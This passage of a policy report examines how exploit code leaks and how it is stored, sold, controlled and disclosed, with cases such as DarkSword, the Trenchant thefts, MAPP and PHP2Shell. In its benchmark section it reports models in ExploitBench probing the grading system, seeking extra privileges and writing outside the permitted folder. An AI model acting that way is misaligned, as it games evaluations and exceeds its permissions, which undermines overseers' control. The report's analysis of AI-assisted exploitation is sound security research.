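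The links between DarkSword's early users are just as uncertain. PARS Defense may have supplied its own customers, but that would not explain how UNC6353 got the kit. The origin of the GitHub copy is a little clearer, because it contained Russian-language comments, as did the version that UNC6353 put on Ukrainian websites. Someone may have copied it from one of those sites, since an exploit on a web page has to send its code to the visitor's phone. Google's analysts collected Coruna from live attacks in much the same way.

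With EternalBlue, the public knows who published the exploit and when, but not how the Shadow Brokers got it out of the NSA.

These gaps make it hard to judge which controls would have helped. Stricter terms of sale might have prevented the leak if a customer resold Coruna, and more secure storage might have prevented it if an employee stole the code. Neither would have made much difference if an outsider copied the code from an attack in progress, because using the code exposed it.

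### How far the comparison applies to AI-made exploits

All three are older than the restricted models described earlier, so those models did not produce them. Attackers had DarkSword by early November 2025, three months before OpenAI began its trusted access pilot and five months before Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to outsiders. Coruna was in use in February 2025.

AI may have helped with parts of the two iPhone kits. Google's analysts thought that a language model might have written some of the comments in the Chinese criminals' theft software. The exploits themselves had comments in native English. A note by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) refers to evidence of AI-assisted design in DarkSword. Ordinary coding models could have given this sort of help in 2025. Helping with design or comments is a much smaller contribution than finding six flaws and chaining them together.

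The contractor incident of April 2026 was a different kind of leak because it let outsiders use Mythos Preview rather than giving them a saved exploit.

A leak should have much the same consequences whoever wrote the code, because a phone without the patch is vulnerable either way. The first user's purpose also does little to limit how others use the code later. UNC6353 used Coruna to attack selected visitors, and within months criminals were using the same exploits on anyone who opened their websites. An exploit that a vetted tester made to check a patch could also reach criminals.

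These three cases show how bad a leak can get, but they cannot show how often exploits leak. Investigators know about them because they led to large or unusual attacks. Other exploits may have leaked and never worked again, or may still be in use undetected.

These exploits probably differ most from AI-made ones in cost. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told CyberScoop that iPhone exploits are among the most expensive to research and build. That expense makes them worth selling and gives the first owner a reason to guard them. Mythos Preview's Windows chains cost about $2,000 each, although they used flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. If Larch's tester can make another malicious photo for the price of a laptop, she has little reason to sell the first one to a broker. She also has less reason to check whether it has gone missing from her project folder.

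A leak could do much more harm if it contained many exploits. A well-funded developer wrote Coruna's 23 exploits. The researchers using GPT-6 Cyber produced hundreds for Linux alone, most of them for previously unknown flaws. EternalBlue and DarkSword became public after patches were available, so users could protect themselves by updating. Someone who stole a large collection of new exploits might publish it before maintainers had fixed most of the flaws. Volunteers would then have to write hundreds of patches while attackers were already using the exploits.

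Most of that collection would still be less useful than a finished kit. The Linux exploits start from an ordinary user's account, so an outside attacker would first need another exploit to get in. Coruna's developers had also done the tedious work of connecting the exploits, supporting many iOS versions and choosing the right chain for each visitor. A thief with hundreds of separate files would have to do much of this work or find a model that would help.

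Attackers who can use a strong model without safeguards may not need a leaked exploit, because they can have the model write one from a published patch. Stopping the spread of copies would do little against them. For attackers with a weaker model, a leaked exploit is more useful than it used to be. Cole said AI makes exploit code easier to customise. The parts of DarkSword that operators changed most often were the ones that had to fit a particular iOS version, and a model that could not have found any of DarkSword's six flaws might still be able to make those changes.

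## Rules for storing, sharing and selling exploit code

Larch's tester should decide how to handle the malicious photo before she makes it, and she may not need it at all. Priya's damaged photo crashes the old booking program, so if it doesn't crash the new version, the fix probably works. Nobody can steal a client list with a photo that only causes crashes. An exploit is worth making if Larch wants to know how much an attacker could have taken, or suspects that the fix blocks only one way of using the flaw.

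If the tester makes the exploit, a test machine with no internet connection is a safer place to keep it than a project folder that the whole firm can open. The firm then decides who may open the file and whether to record each copy. Larch may ask for the photo too, although a written report would give it most of what it needs. After the test, the tester can delete her copy and have her colleague delete the other.

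Deleting an exploit is painful when specialists spent months writing it. A tester loses little by deleting one that a model wrote, because she can pay to have the model write it again as long as her firm keeps its access.

### What the AI developers require

Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed conditions for vetted users, but nearly all of these conditions concern the model and the account. The table lists the closest published condition for each decision the tester has to make.

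| Decision | Closest published condition |
|---|---|
| Whether to create the exploit | Both companies limit exploit development to vetted users |
| Where to store it | Anthropic requires testing teams to work on devices their organisation controls |
| Who may open it | Anthropic requires a named team and background checks, but for use of the model |
| What to log | Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, which covers requests and not later copying |
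| Who may receive it | Anthropic can approve a firm to give clients finished results that its staff have reviewed; OpenAI bars resale of access to the model |
| When to destroy it | None in either company's programme announcements |

As published, these conditions would stop the tester from lending a friend her login but not from keeping the photo for ten years.

Anthropic expects Glasswing's partners to share information and good practice with each other where they can, but its public description of the programme likewise contains no rule on storing, passing on or deleting exploits. Nor does it describe how Anthropic stores the exploits from its own tests. The company does limit what it publishes, and withholds the details of a flaw until there is a fix. It also plans to draw up recommendations with security organisations on topics that may include disclosure, software updates and automated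 patching, but it does not list exploit storage among them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with partners may be stricter than their public pages, but outsiders cannot check those contracts.

### The Trenchant thefts

Trenchant stored its exploits much more securely than they would be in a project folder, but one of its managers still took at least eight exploits or parts of exploits. The company is a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, which formed it from two Australian firms it bought in 2018. Trenchant makes zero-day exploits and other hacking tools and sells them only to the US government and selected allies. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, Trenchant kept sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet, to stop anyone breaking in from outside.

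Peter Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, and by 2016 had joined a company that later became part of Trenchant. In April 2022 he opened an email account under the name John Taylor and offered an exploit to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. They agreed on a price of about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Williams copied code from the company's networks in Washington and Sydney onto a portable drive, moved it to a personal computer and sent it to the broker through encrypted channels.

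Each sale had its own written contract. Operation Zero paid part of the price once it had confirmed that the code worked, and promised more if the code kept working. One deal included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Support is valuable because a software update can break an exploit, and the buyer then needs someone who can repair it. Another deal, from December 2023, was worth $2 million. In total, the contracts promised Williams more than $4 million, and he received at least $1.3 million.

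In October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the person conducting its internal investigation. The investigation concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had connected an air-gapped device to the internet.

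In February 2025 Williams suspended another employee during a video call. The man later heard from colleagues that the company suspected him of leaking exploits for Chrome, which he denies. Trenchant fired him. Williams may have been trying to shift the blame, but the court documents do not address this.

By then the stolen code had probably spread beyond the first buyer. Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reported that Williams admitted to the FBI that he had recognised code he wrote and sold to the Russians being used by a South Korean broker, and that he sold at least one more tool afterwards. How the broker got the code is not public. Operation Zero may have resold it, since the US Treasury later found that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom the Treasury did not name.

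In June 2025 Williams signed a contract for another $500,000, delivered the code, and met FBI agents days later to discuss the theft. In a July interview he told them that someone with access to the network would most likely have avoided setting off an alert by copying the files to a separate device. Agents confronted him with evidence in August, and he admitted that he had done this.

A federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The department put the company's loss at $35 million, a figure Williams himself had given for at least two of the tools. His lawyer objected that the defence had little chance to question the company's account of the harm. When Williams pleaded guilty, a US attorney said hackers had likely used the exploits against many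 victims, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Neither announcement identifies a victim other than the company and its government customers. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports that prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing.

The air gap seems to have kept outsiders out, since the inquiry found no sign of an external break-in, but it could not stop an employee with permission to open the files. The rule limiting sales to friendly governments also failed, because it bound the company's sales staff and Williams was selling on his own account. If the network had alerts, his copying either did not trigger them or they did not lead anyone to him. The worst failure was letting Williams, a suspect, oversee the inquiry for months while he went on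 selling.

Trenchant might have caught Williams earlier if a second person had been required to approve every copy, or if someone outside the unit had run the investigation. Both measures slow down legitimate work, but they matter more as collections grow. One person with a portable drive could take the exploits that researchers wrote with GPT-6 Cyber for all 948 Linux flaws as easily as Williams took eight components.

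Prosecutors charged Williams with theft of trade secrets. US law protects a trade secret only if its secrecy gives it economic value and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Trenchant's precautions therefore probably helped the prosecution even though they did not prevent the theft. A testing firm that leaves a $2,000 exploit in an open folder could find it harder to prove trade secret theft.

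### Microsoft's advance warnings

Trenchant wanted to keep its code away from almost everyone, whereas Microsoft deliberately shares sensitive information with other companies every month. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it gives security firms details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that the firms' products can block attacks on customers who have not yet updated. Sometimes it also gives them proof-of-concept code for testing.

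Members sign a confidentiality agreement, but Microsoft has long doubted that this is enough. On Microsoft's security blog, Van Horenbeeck (2012) acknowledged that someone could misuse the information and said the company therefore released it only shortly before each update. That same month, Microsoft removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its agreement (Microsoft, *MAPP Update*, 2012). Proof-of-concept code for a Windows flaw had leaked, and SecurityWeek reported that it contained markers used by Microsoft's security team.

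In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two more Chinese members of leaking information about flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign that it blamed on a Chinese espionage group. The next suspected leak came in 2025. Microsoft told members about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Hackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal.

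Several security experts thought a member had probably misused the warning. The timing was consistent with that, but also with an attacker having found the flaws independently. Microsoft investigated and said only that it had several working theories. China denied any involvement.

In July 2025, without waiting for proof, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, Claims Journal (2025) reported. The change affected at least a dozen Chinese firms, which would instead get a general written description when the patch came out. Microsoft's current rules give these firms general information six hours before the patch, still without the code. Most other members get 24 hours' notice, and experienced ones get five days. Microsoft also invites a few highly trusted firms to help test its guidance.

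A 2021 Chinese rule requires any company or researcher who identifies a flaw to tell China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, according to Claims Journal. A confidentiality agreement is a weak safeguard when the recipient's government can require disclosure. If the rule applies to flaws a company learns about from Microsoft, a member with five days' notice would have to report about three days before the patch. With six hours' notice, the deadline would fall after the patch, although the member could still report at once.

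Microsoft's response leaves Chinese security firms with less time and less material to protect their customers. Dakota Cary, who studies China at the security company SentinelOne, still called it a "fantastic change" because those firms have to respond to their government's incentives.

AI makes sending a description instead of code less effective as a safeguard. Recipients used to need a lot of skilled work to turn a description into an attack. Mythos wrote an exploit for one disclosed Windows flaw in 31 minutes, well within a six-hour warning. The comparison is rough because Mythos may have had more information than a general description would give, but Microsoft can no longer count on withholding code to delay a capable attacker for long.

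MAPP also turns away companies that make attack tools, including tools that testers use with permission. Microsoft needs partners who can detect attacks. A firm like the one Larch hired would probably not qualify, but Anthropic designed Red Team Access for such firms, which need to carry out attacks.

### What researchers do with exploits from their tests

Researchers who measure models' hacking skills also end up with working exploits. The two academic tests from May 2026, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, used flaws that already had patches and ran the models inside containers, which are isolated software environments. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues blocked nearly all outside connections, allowing only those needed to install standard tools. This reduced the risk of an accident and stopped the models from looking up answers.

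The ExploitBench containers also had to restrict what the models could do. Lee and Brumley reviewed 615 runs and found 19 serious cases of a model probing the grading system or trying to gain extra privileges, and two attempts to write files outside the permitted folder. The containers blocked all of them. A tester who lets a model work on her ordinary laptop has no such barrier between the exploit and the rest of her files.

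The two teams published different material. Lee and Brumley released their code, the containers and the full transcripts of the public models, but they do not list transcripts from Mythos Preview, which was not public at the time. The released transcripts contain a complete exploit for at most one flaw, whereas Mythos Preview's would contain exploits for 18.

Wang and colleagues based their tests on inputs that trigger a flaw without taking control. Where a full Linux exploit was already public, they cut it down to such an input. Their paper includes a walkthrough of one exploit that GPT-5.4 wrote for V8, but that exploit fails when the normal defences are on. They promised to withhold material related to any new flaws they found until a patch was available or 90 days had passed. The 90-day limit would allow them to release an exploit for a flaw that still has no patch.

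Anthropic's practice is closer to redaction. Once patches existed, it described some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, and in some cases the exploits. For the other flaws, it published only hash commitments.

Other scientists have good reason to want more than this, because a company that sells access to a model benefits from impressive scores, and a reader who cannot run the exploit has to trust the company's grading. Conference instructions reproduced in an appendix to Lee and Brumley's paper require authors to list everything needed to evaluate their work and to justify whatever they withhold. They encourage partial or redacted versions where full release would be dangerous.

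Wang and colleagues argue that their data poses no immediate risk because the makers of the software had patched every flaw. That argument needs qualification, because attackers have used leaked kits long after patches came out. In January 2024, Apple fixed the newest flaw that the Coruna kit needed to get into a phone, but the attack through Optimizely in November 2026 still used the kit. V8 also runs in many products besides Chrome, some of which may take much longer to update. The extra danger from a release depends mainly on what is already public. A second exploit for a flaw with a well-known working one adds little, but the first reliable exploit for a flaw that attackers had dismissed as too difficult could be valuable to them.

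Researchers can often let others check their results without publishing the exploits. They can release the flawed program, the grading system and the scores, so that anyone could repeat the test with another model, and let a few outside experts check the exploits under supervision. But developers could also use a public test to train models. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to allow this, and its automatic grader would reward a model each time it got further with an exploit. Someone with an open-weight model could use ExploitBench to make that model better at writing exploits, even if the researchers never released any.

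### Export controls

A private agreement covers only the people who sign it, but governments can restrict transfers by law. The oldest international attempt to restrict transfers of exploits is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The members include Russia but not China. Each member applies the arrangement through its own law because it is not a treaty.

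In 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", which roughly means software that gets past a device's defences to take data or run someone else's instructions. The controls apply to systems built to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. An exploit kit, with its delivery system and control page, is therefore more clearly covered than a single malicious photo.

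Security researchers complained that the wording could catch ordinary bug reports. In 2017 the members exempted technology that people share for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The disclosure exemption covers communication with those responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the fix. If Larch were in another country, the tester could explain the exploit to its programmers without a licence.

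The US Commerce Department proposed a strict version of these controls in 2015 and dropped it after companies and researchers objected. A narrower rule took effect in March 2022. It requires a licence for the listed items, but a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports allows most transfers without one. The exception excludes countries such as Iran and North Korea and is limited for many buyers in China and Russia. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to break into systems without permission.

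Software that anyone can freely download is generally outside US export controls. This protects researchers who publish their work, but it also means a licensing system can do very little about a kit like DarkSword once someone has put it on GitHub.

### The Pall Mall code and sanctions on brokers

Export controls include little on how a seller should store its code. The Pall Mall Process, which France and the UK launched in 2024 to deal with the commercial market in hacking tools, addresses this more directly. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), published by the UK government, recommends that governments encourage agencies and companies to secure their systems well enough to prevent "unintended dissemination" of such tools. It also recommends that export licences name a specific user and a lawful purpose, and take into account the risk that the tool will end up with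 someone else.

The code is aimed at companies like Trenchant. It would not have covered EternalBlue, because the process excludes tools that governments develop themselves. The code is voluntary, and 27 countries had signed it by July 2026, according to *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). Israel and India, where important vendors are based, were not taking part. The code has no way to hold signatories to their promises, and Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that without one it becomes a mere declaration of intent. She doubts that governments would accept anything stronger, since many regard these tools as important to their security.

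A separate code for companies was due in November 2026. Replies to a consultation on it showed that vendors differed widely in how carefully they vetted customers. The companies that join such talks may not be the ones that most need rules. The Record reported criticism that participants such as NCC Group and Thales do not sell the services causing concern.

Sanctions can reach a broker that has no interest in joining. On the day Williams was sentenced, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. The sanctions freeze any property they have under US jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from doing business with them, according to MeriTalk. They were the first imposed under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The government also sanctioned two related firms operating in the United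 Arab Emirates, one of which was also active in Uzbekistan, so the sanctions covered part of the network through which the broker might resell code.

The sanctions came almost four years after Williams's first sale and could not recover the code. They may still make future sales harder, because banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and foreign partners that help with one risk losing access to the US market. A broker whose main customer is the Russian government can probably tolerate that risk, but a South Korean or Emirati intermediary has more to lose.

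### Exploits written by AI

None of these measures treats an exploit differently because a model wrote it. Wassenaar defines intrusion software by what it does. The charge against Williams depended on who owned the code. According to Claims Journal, China's reporting duty begins when a company or researcher identifies a flaw. The Pall Mall code mentions that AI is likely to make hacking tools more available and harder to monitor, but it has no separate rule for AI-generated tools.

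Ignoring who wrote the code makes sense for a saved file but is less helpful when a model is generating the code. The existing rules were not written for that situation, and export law assumes that the sender knows what is being sent. When a model on American servers writes an exploit for a tester in Brazil, the code crosses a border before anyone at the developer has seen it. The developer could argue that it supplied only a general-purpose service, and the tester could argue that she imported only what she had asked for.

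### The objection from defenders

Many security researchers accept that criminals and abusive governments should not be able to buy exploits, but fear that broad controls will mostly burden defenders. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose Hacking Policy Council represents researchers and security companies, warned that references to "researcher controls" in the Pall Mall code could lead to restrictive licensing. But the clause concerns only researchers who work under contract to governments, and other parts of the code protect authorised testing, bug bounty schemes and coordinated disclosure. The council helped get those protections into the code, but it worries about how national governments will turn the clause into law.

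The Trenchant case partly supports the researchers. Williams used a false name, encrypted messages and cryptocurrency for sales that were already illegal, and he would not have applied for a licence. An honest tester would apply and then wait, perhaps while clinics were running the flawed program. Licences are more useful against companies that sell openly, such as the surveillance vendor whose customer was the first known user of Coruna, because these companies have offices, employees and a government that can refuse permission.

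The number of exploits that models can produce strengthens the researchers' argument. An official could reasonably spend a week on the sale of one iPhone exploit chain, but reviewing exploits for 948 Linux flaws one at a time would take years. Maintainers in dozens of countries may also need to see them. The disclosure exemption should cover much of what the researchers tell those maintainers. It fits less well when a security company wants the same exploits to test whether its products can block them, because the company is not responsible for fixing Linux. The US exception would probably allow most such transfers, but a country that adopted the controls without an equally broad exception could leave its defenders waiting for permission.

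## Delaying publication until software is patched

Priya kept quiet for 50 days, from her email to Larch on 1 March until the fix on 20 April. If she had posted the damaged photo online, anyone could have used it to crash the booking pages of 400 clinics that had no fix to install. Coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent this. It also covers when to publish the technical details after the fix, because a good description of a flaw gives an attacker much of what they need to write an exploit.

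### How coordinated disclosure works

The finder first reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software and explains how to reproduce it. If nobody answers, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to reach the maintainer. The embargo starts with the report. While it lasts, the maintainer confirms the flaw, decides how serious it is, writes a fix and checks that it breaks nothing else. Some companies, such as Microsoft, also warn security firms shortly before releasing the patch.

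The finder usually sets a deadline, because a maintainer without one may leave a flaw unfixed for years. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder may publish anyway, so that users can at least switch off the faulty feature. If the patch arrives in time, many finders wait a few more weeks to publish the technical details, so that people can install the patch first.

Publishing exploit code is a separate decision from describing the flaw. Larch could explain in writing what its program got wrong, and other software makers could check their own code for the same mistake without seeing the tester's malicious photo. The photo would help a company test whether its security product blocks the attack, but it would also help a thief carry out the attack.

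### Who waits how long

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Schneier (2025) explains in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* that if the fix comes before then, the team allows another 30 days for people to install it. Since July 2025 it has also announced, about a week after each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025), who announced the change for Project Zero, wanted fixes to pass between companies faster. A chip maker may fix its driver months before a phone maker adds the fix to an update, and the phone's owner is unprotected until then.

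Schneier had mixed feelings about these early notices. They contain no technical details, but anyone with a capable AI model can use them to narrow the search for flaws. On 3 November 2026, about three quarters of the open reports in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* concerned Apple software, mostly the parts that handle images.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its terms were "90 plus 45 days", meaning maintainers had up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users had another 45 to install the patch. In November the company shortened both periods for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days to fix flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days to fix the rest, with a 30-day wait after a patch. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit remains seven days.

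Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes a software flaw only with the maintainer's explicit consent. It makes exceptions if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer doesn't respond. The policy sets no fixed dates for publication.

The last column applies each policy to Priya's dates.

| Policy | Time allowed for a fix | Wait after the patch | When full details of Larch's flaw come out |
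|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days | 4 June |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | 30 days | 31 March if high or critical, 20 days before the patch |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days | 20 May |
| OpenAI | No fixed limit | No fixed wait | Usually when Larch agrees |

Larch could ask for more time. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company may grant a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress. That would move publication to 14 April, which is still six days too early. Anthropic also generally accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is. If Larch rated the flaw as medium and also got the extension, it would have until 29 April and would make the deadline.

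Severity ratings affect the publication schedule, and an AI model assigns the first rating. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that human reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a blog post for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity writes that Anthropic later acknowledged that Claude had rated flaws as more serious than outside reviewers did.

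Garrity also found the 90-plus-45-day policy contradictory. Anthropic promised in one clause to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, and in another to wait 45 days after the patch. It may have meant to publish a short notice first and full details later. The new version has the same two clauses with shorter time periods.

### How many flaws have patches

In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 flaws, or 1.7% of the 37,966 potential vulnerabilities that Claude models had found. Those 629 were about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to 680 open-source projects. The November figures include other Claude models, so the patching rate for Mythos Preview alone could be higher or lower.

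The first delay is in checking the candidate flaws. Six outside security firms reproduce each one and judge its severity before writing a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step, and had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws. (Some of the others were duplicates or flaws that the maintainer was unlikely to fix.) Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 candidates without the outside check, in some cases because they had asked for unreviewed findings.

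Once the reports go out, maintainers become the bottleneck. They had acknowledged 3,635 reports by November, but nearly 4,500 reported flaws still had no known patch. If Anthropic hired more reviewers, it would mostly add to that backlog. Someone who knows the project has to confirm each flaw, change the code without breaking other programs that rely on it, and release a new version. Better AI models have made this harder in one respect. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says maintainers used to receive mostly worthless AI-written reports and now receive good ones. The good reports create more work for maintainers, who could dismiss the worthless ones fairly quickly.

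Some of the 4,500 are recent. Anthropic attaches a suggested patch where it can, and agrees on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. Even so, the backlog of unreported candidates has grown from about 21,000 to about 33,000. Garrity estimated from early figures, when 1,596 of 23,019 candidates had reached maintainers in about 60 days, that clearing the rest would take about 2.4 years. Anthropic has since more than tripled the number it has reported, but its models have added candidates faster.

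The count of 629 also says little about users' devices, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the fix.

### Hash commitments

With so many flaws still secret, outsiders have had to take much of Anthropic's account on trust. Hash commitments are meant to make that account easier to check later. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string.

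According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company hashes a file for each flaw. The file contains the project's name, the flaw's location, a description, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings. It also includes a hash of the proof of concept, but not the proof of concept itself. Anthropic lists the file hashes in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. When the disclosure period for a flaw ends, the company publishes the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the ledger.

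People who make such commitments often add a random value to the document, because a hash hides only what others can't guess. If Priya had hashed the words "Larch, photo upload, critical", a rival could have hashed thousands of similar phrases until one matched. With a long random number in the document, the rival would have to guess the number too. Anthropic's list of hashed fields does not include a random value, but this probably matters little because nobody is likely to guess a long technical description word for word.

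A match proves that Anthropic had that exact document by the time the hash appeared, so it cannot have rewritten its finding after reading someone else's. It does not prove that the flaw was serious or that Anthropic found it first. The ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash went online, so an outsider who wants firm evidence of the date needs a saved copy of the page.

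A company could also publish thousands of hashes and later reveal only the findings that made it look good. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash and by marking any that it withdraws. But checking a hash requires the whole file, including the steps to reproduce the flaw, so the public can't verify a finding until attackers can see those steps too.

Hash commitments don't prevent theft. The original file and the proof of concept remain readable on someone's computer, and an insider like Peter Williams at Trenchant could copy both without changing the hash in the ledger.

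### What a delay is worth

Suppose one million devices have a flaw, a patch is available, and the number of unpatched devices halves every 30 days. An attacker gets an exploit that leaks some time after the patch. One way to measure the exposure is in device-days, where one device-day means that one unpatched device was open to attack for one day. If the exploit leaks *t* days after the patch, the total from then on is

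1,000,000 × 2^(−*t*/30) × (30 / ln 2)

The last part, about 43.3, is the average number of days that a device still unpatched at the time of the leak will stay that way.

| When the exploit leaks | Unpatched devices at that point | Device-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the patch | 1,000,000 | 73 million |
| Patch day | 1,000,000 | 43 million |
| 30 days after | 500,000 | 22 million |
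| 45 days after | 354,000 | 15 million |
| 90 days after | 125,000 | 5.4 million |

A leak 90 days after the patch causes one eighth as much exposure as a leak on patch day. If attackers need the published details to write the exploit, Anthropic's cut in the waiting period from 45 days to 30 raises the exposure from about 15 million device-days to 22 million.

The example assumes that every device updates eventually, that the leak does not change how fast people update, and that attackers can use the exploit as soon as it leaks. It also gives a hospital server and an old tablet equal weight. Device-days measure attackers' opportunity, and the number of break-ins could be far lower. Real update speeds vary widely. Windows machines on Microsoft's automatic update service typically reach 90% patched within a week, so a 30-day wait would achieve much more there than in the example.

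Delaying publication prevents much less exposure if some devices never update. If 50,000 of the million never do, like the computer in the closed clinic's back room, they add about 18 million device-days of exposure in the first year after any leak. Over that year, a leak on patch day would cause about 59 million device-days of exposure, and a leak 90 days later about 23 million. The delay would then prevent about 60% of the exposure instead of almost 90%.

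Before the patch, each day that attackers have the exploit adds a full million device-days of exposure. Keeping the exploit secret therefore protects more people per day before the patch is ready than after.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 an embargo on two critical flaws in PHP failed just before it was due to end. PHP is a programming language that runs most of the world's websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

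*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that news of the vulnerabilities leaked one day before the planned announcement. PHP released patches on 21 October, but Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The public leak cannot explain that attempt, so either someone had found a flaw independently or information had already leaked privately.

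The patches set off a worldwide update effort, which Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, called a global vulnerability crisis. Many website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it had installed properly.

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attack attempts became widespread shortly after the patches came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The surge in attempts does not show how many sites attackers got into, because attempts can fail.

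The embargo still achieved most of its purpose, because the leak came so late that PHP could release the patches almost immediately. In the one-million-device example, a leak one day before the patch adds one million device-days to the 43 million that would follow anyway, while a leak 30 days before the patch adds 30 million.

### When a patch is enough to write an exploit

Withholding details of a flaw after its patch is released helps only if attackers can't work out the flaw from the patch. Working it out used to take a specialist. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* describes turning a patch into an exploit as the kind of mechanical analysis AI models excel at, and warns that the gap between a patch's release and a working exploit is shrinking.

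By November, Google had evidence that attackers were using this sort of automation. It reported that an AI framework called exploit_agent had turned flaws into working attacks by itself in real operations (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Google also saw both espionage groups and criminals using several AI agents together to move faster through the stages of a break-in.

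If an attacker can write an exploit on patch day, the exposure in the example returns to 43 million device-days, however long the finder waits to publish. Waiting still helps against gangs that lack such tools, and Google's report does not show that most gangs have them. But each improvement in widely available models makes the wait after a patch less useful. Installing patches faster helps against all of these attackers.

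The embargo before a patch is released is less affected, because attackers have no patch to study. They have to find the flaw themselves or steal the report.

### Does publishing exploit code lead to more attacks?

DarkSword is the clearest case of publication bringing in new attackers. Several groups already had the iPhone exploit kit, but others began using it after it appeared on GitHub, and at least one of them was plainly reusing the published code. EternalBlue led to even more damage after its publication, although a patch already existed.

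PHP2Shell is harder to interpret. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that proofs of concept appeared at about the same time as the patches. The rise in attack attempts could have come from that code, from people studying the patches, or from the publicity. At least one attacker did not need public code, since the attempt that Amazon recorded came before any was published.

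Comparing the number of attacks on flaws with and without public exploits would also be misleading, because researchers tend to write exploits for important, widely used software, and attackers prefer the same targets. A fair test would compare similar flaws patched at about the same time, some with public code and some without.

The type of code also matters. DarkSword and EternalBlue were finished tools for real attacks. A proof of concept that only crashes a program saves an attacker much less work, and defenders can use it to check that a patch works. The case for withholding code is strongest for a reliable exploit in the first weeks after a patch, when many devices are still vulnerable. Anthropic's practice of hashing the proof of concept separately would let the company describe a flaw while keeping the code private for longer.

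### The case for shorter embargoes

Anthropic justifies cutting its disclosure deadline to 30 days by arguing that flaws no longer stay secret for 90. It says the old norms assumed that people would fix flaws at human speed and that two finders would rarely discover the same one. Models can now help with fixes, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company reports seeing more of these rediscoveries but gives no figures.

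Some outside evidence supports this. Garrity points to an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. He also noticed several entries in Anthropic's ledger where the patch came before the report. RAND's estimate that undisclosed flaws last 6.9 years on average dates from 2017, long before models could search code at this scale.

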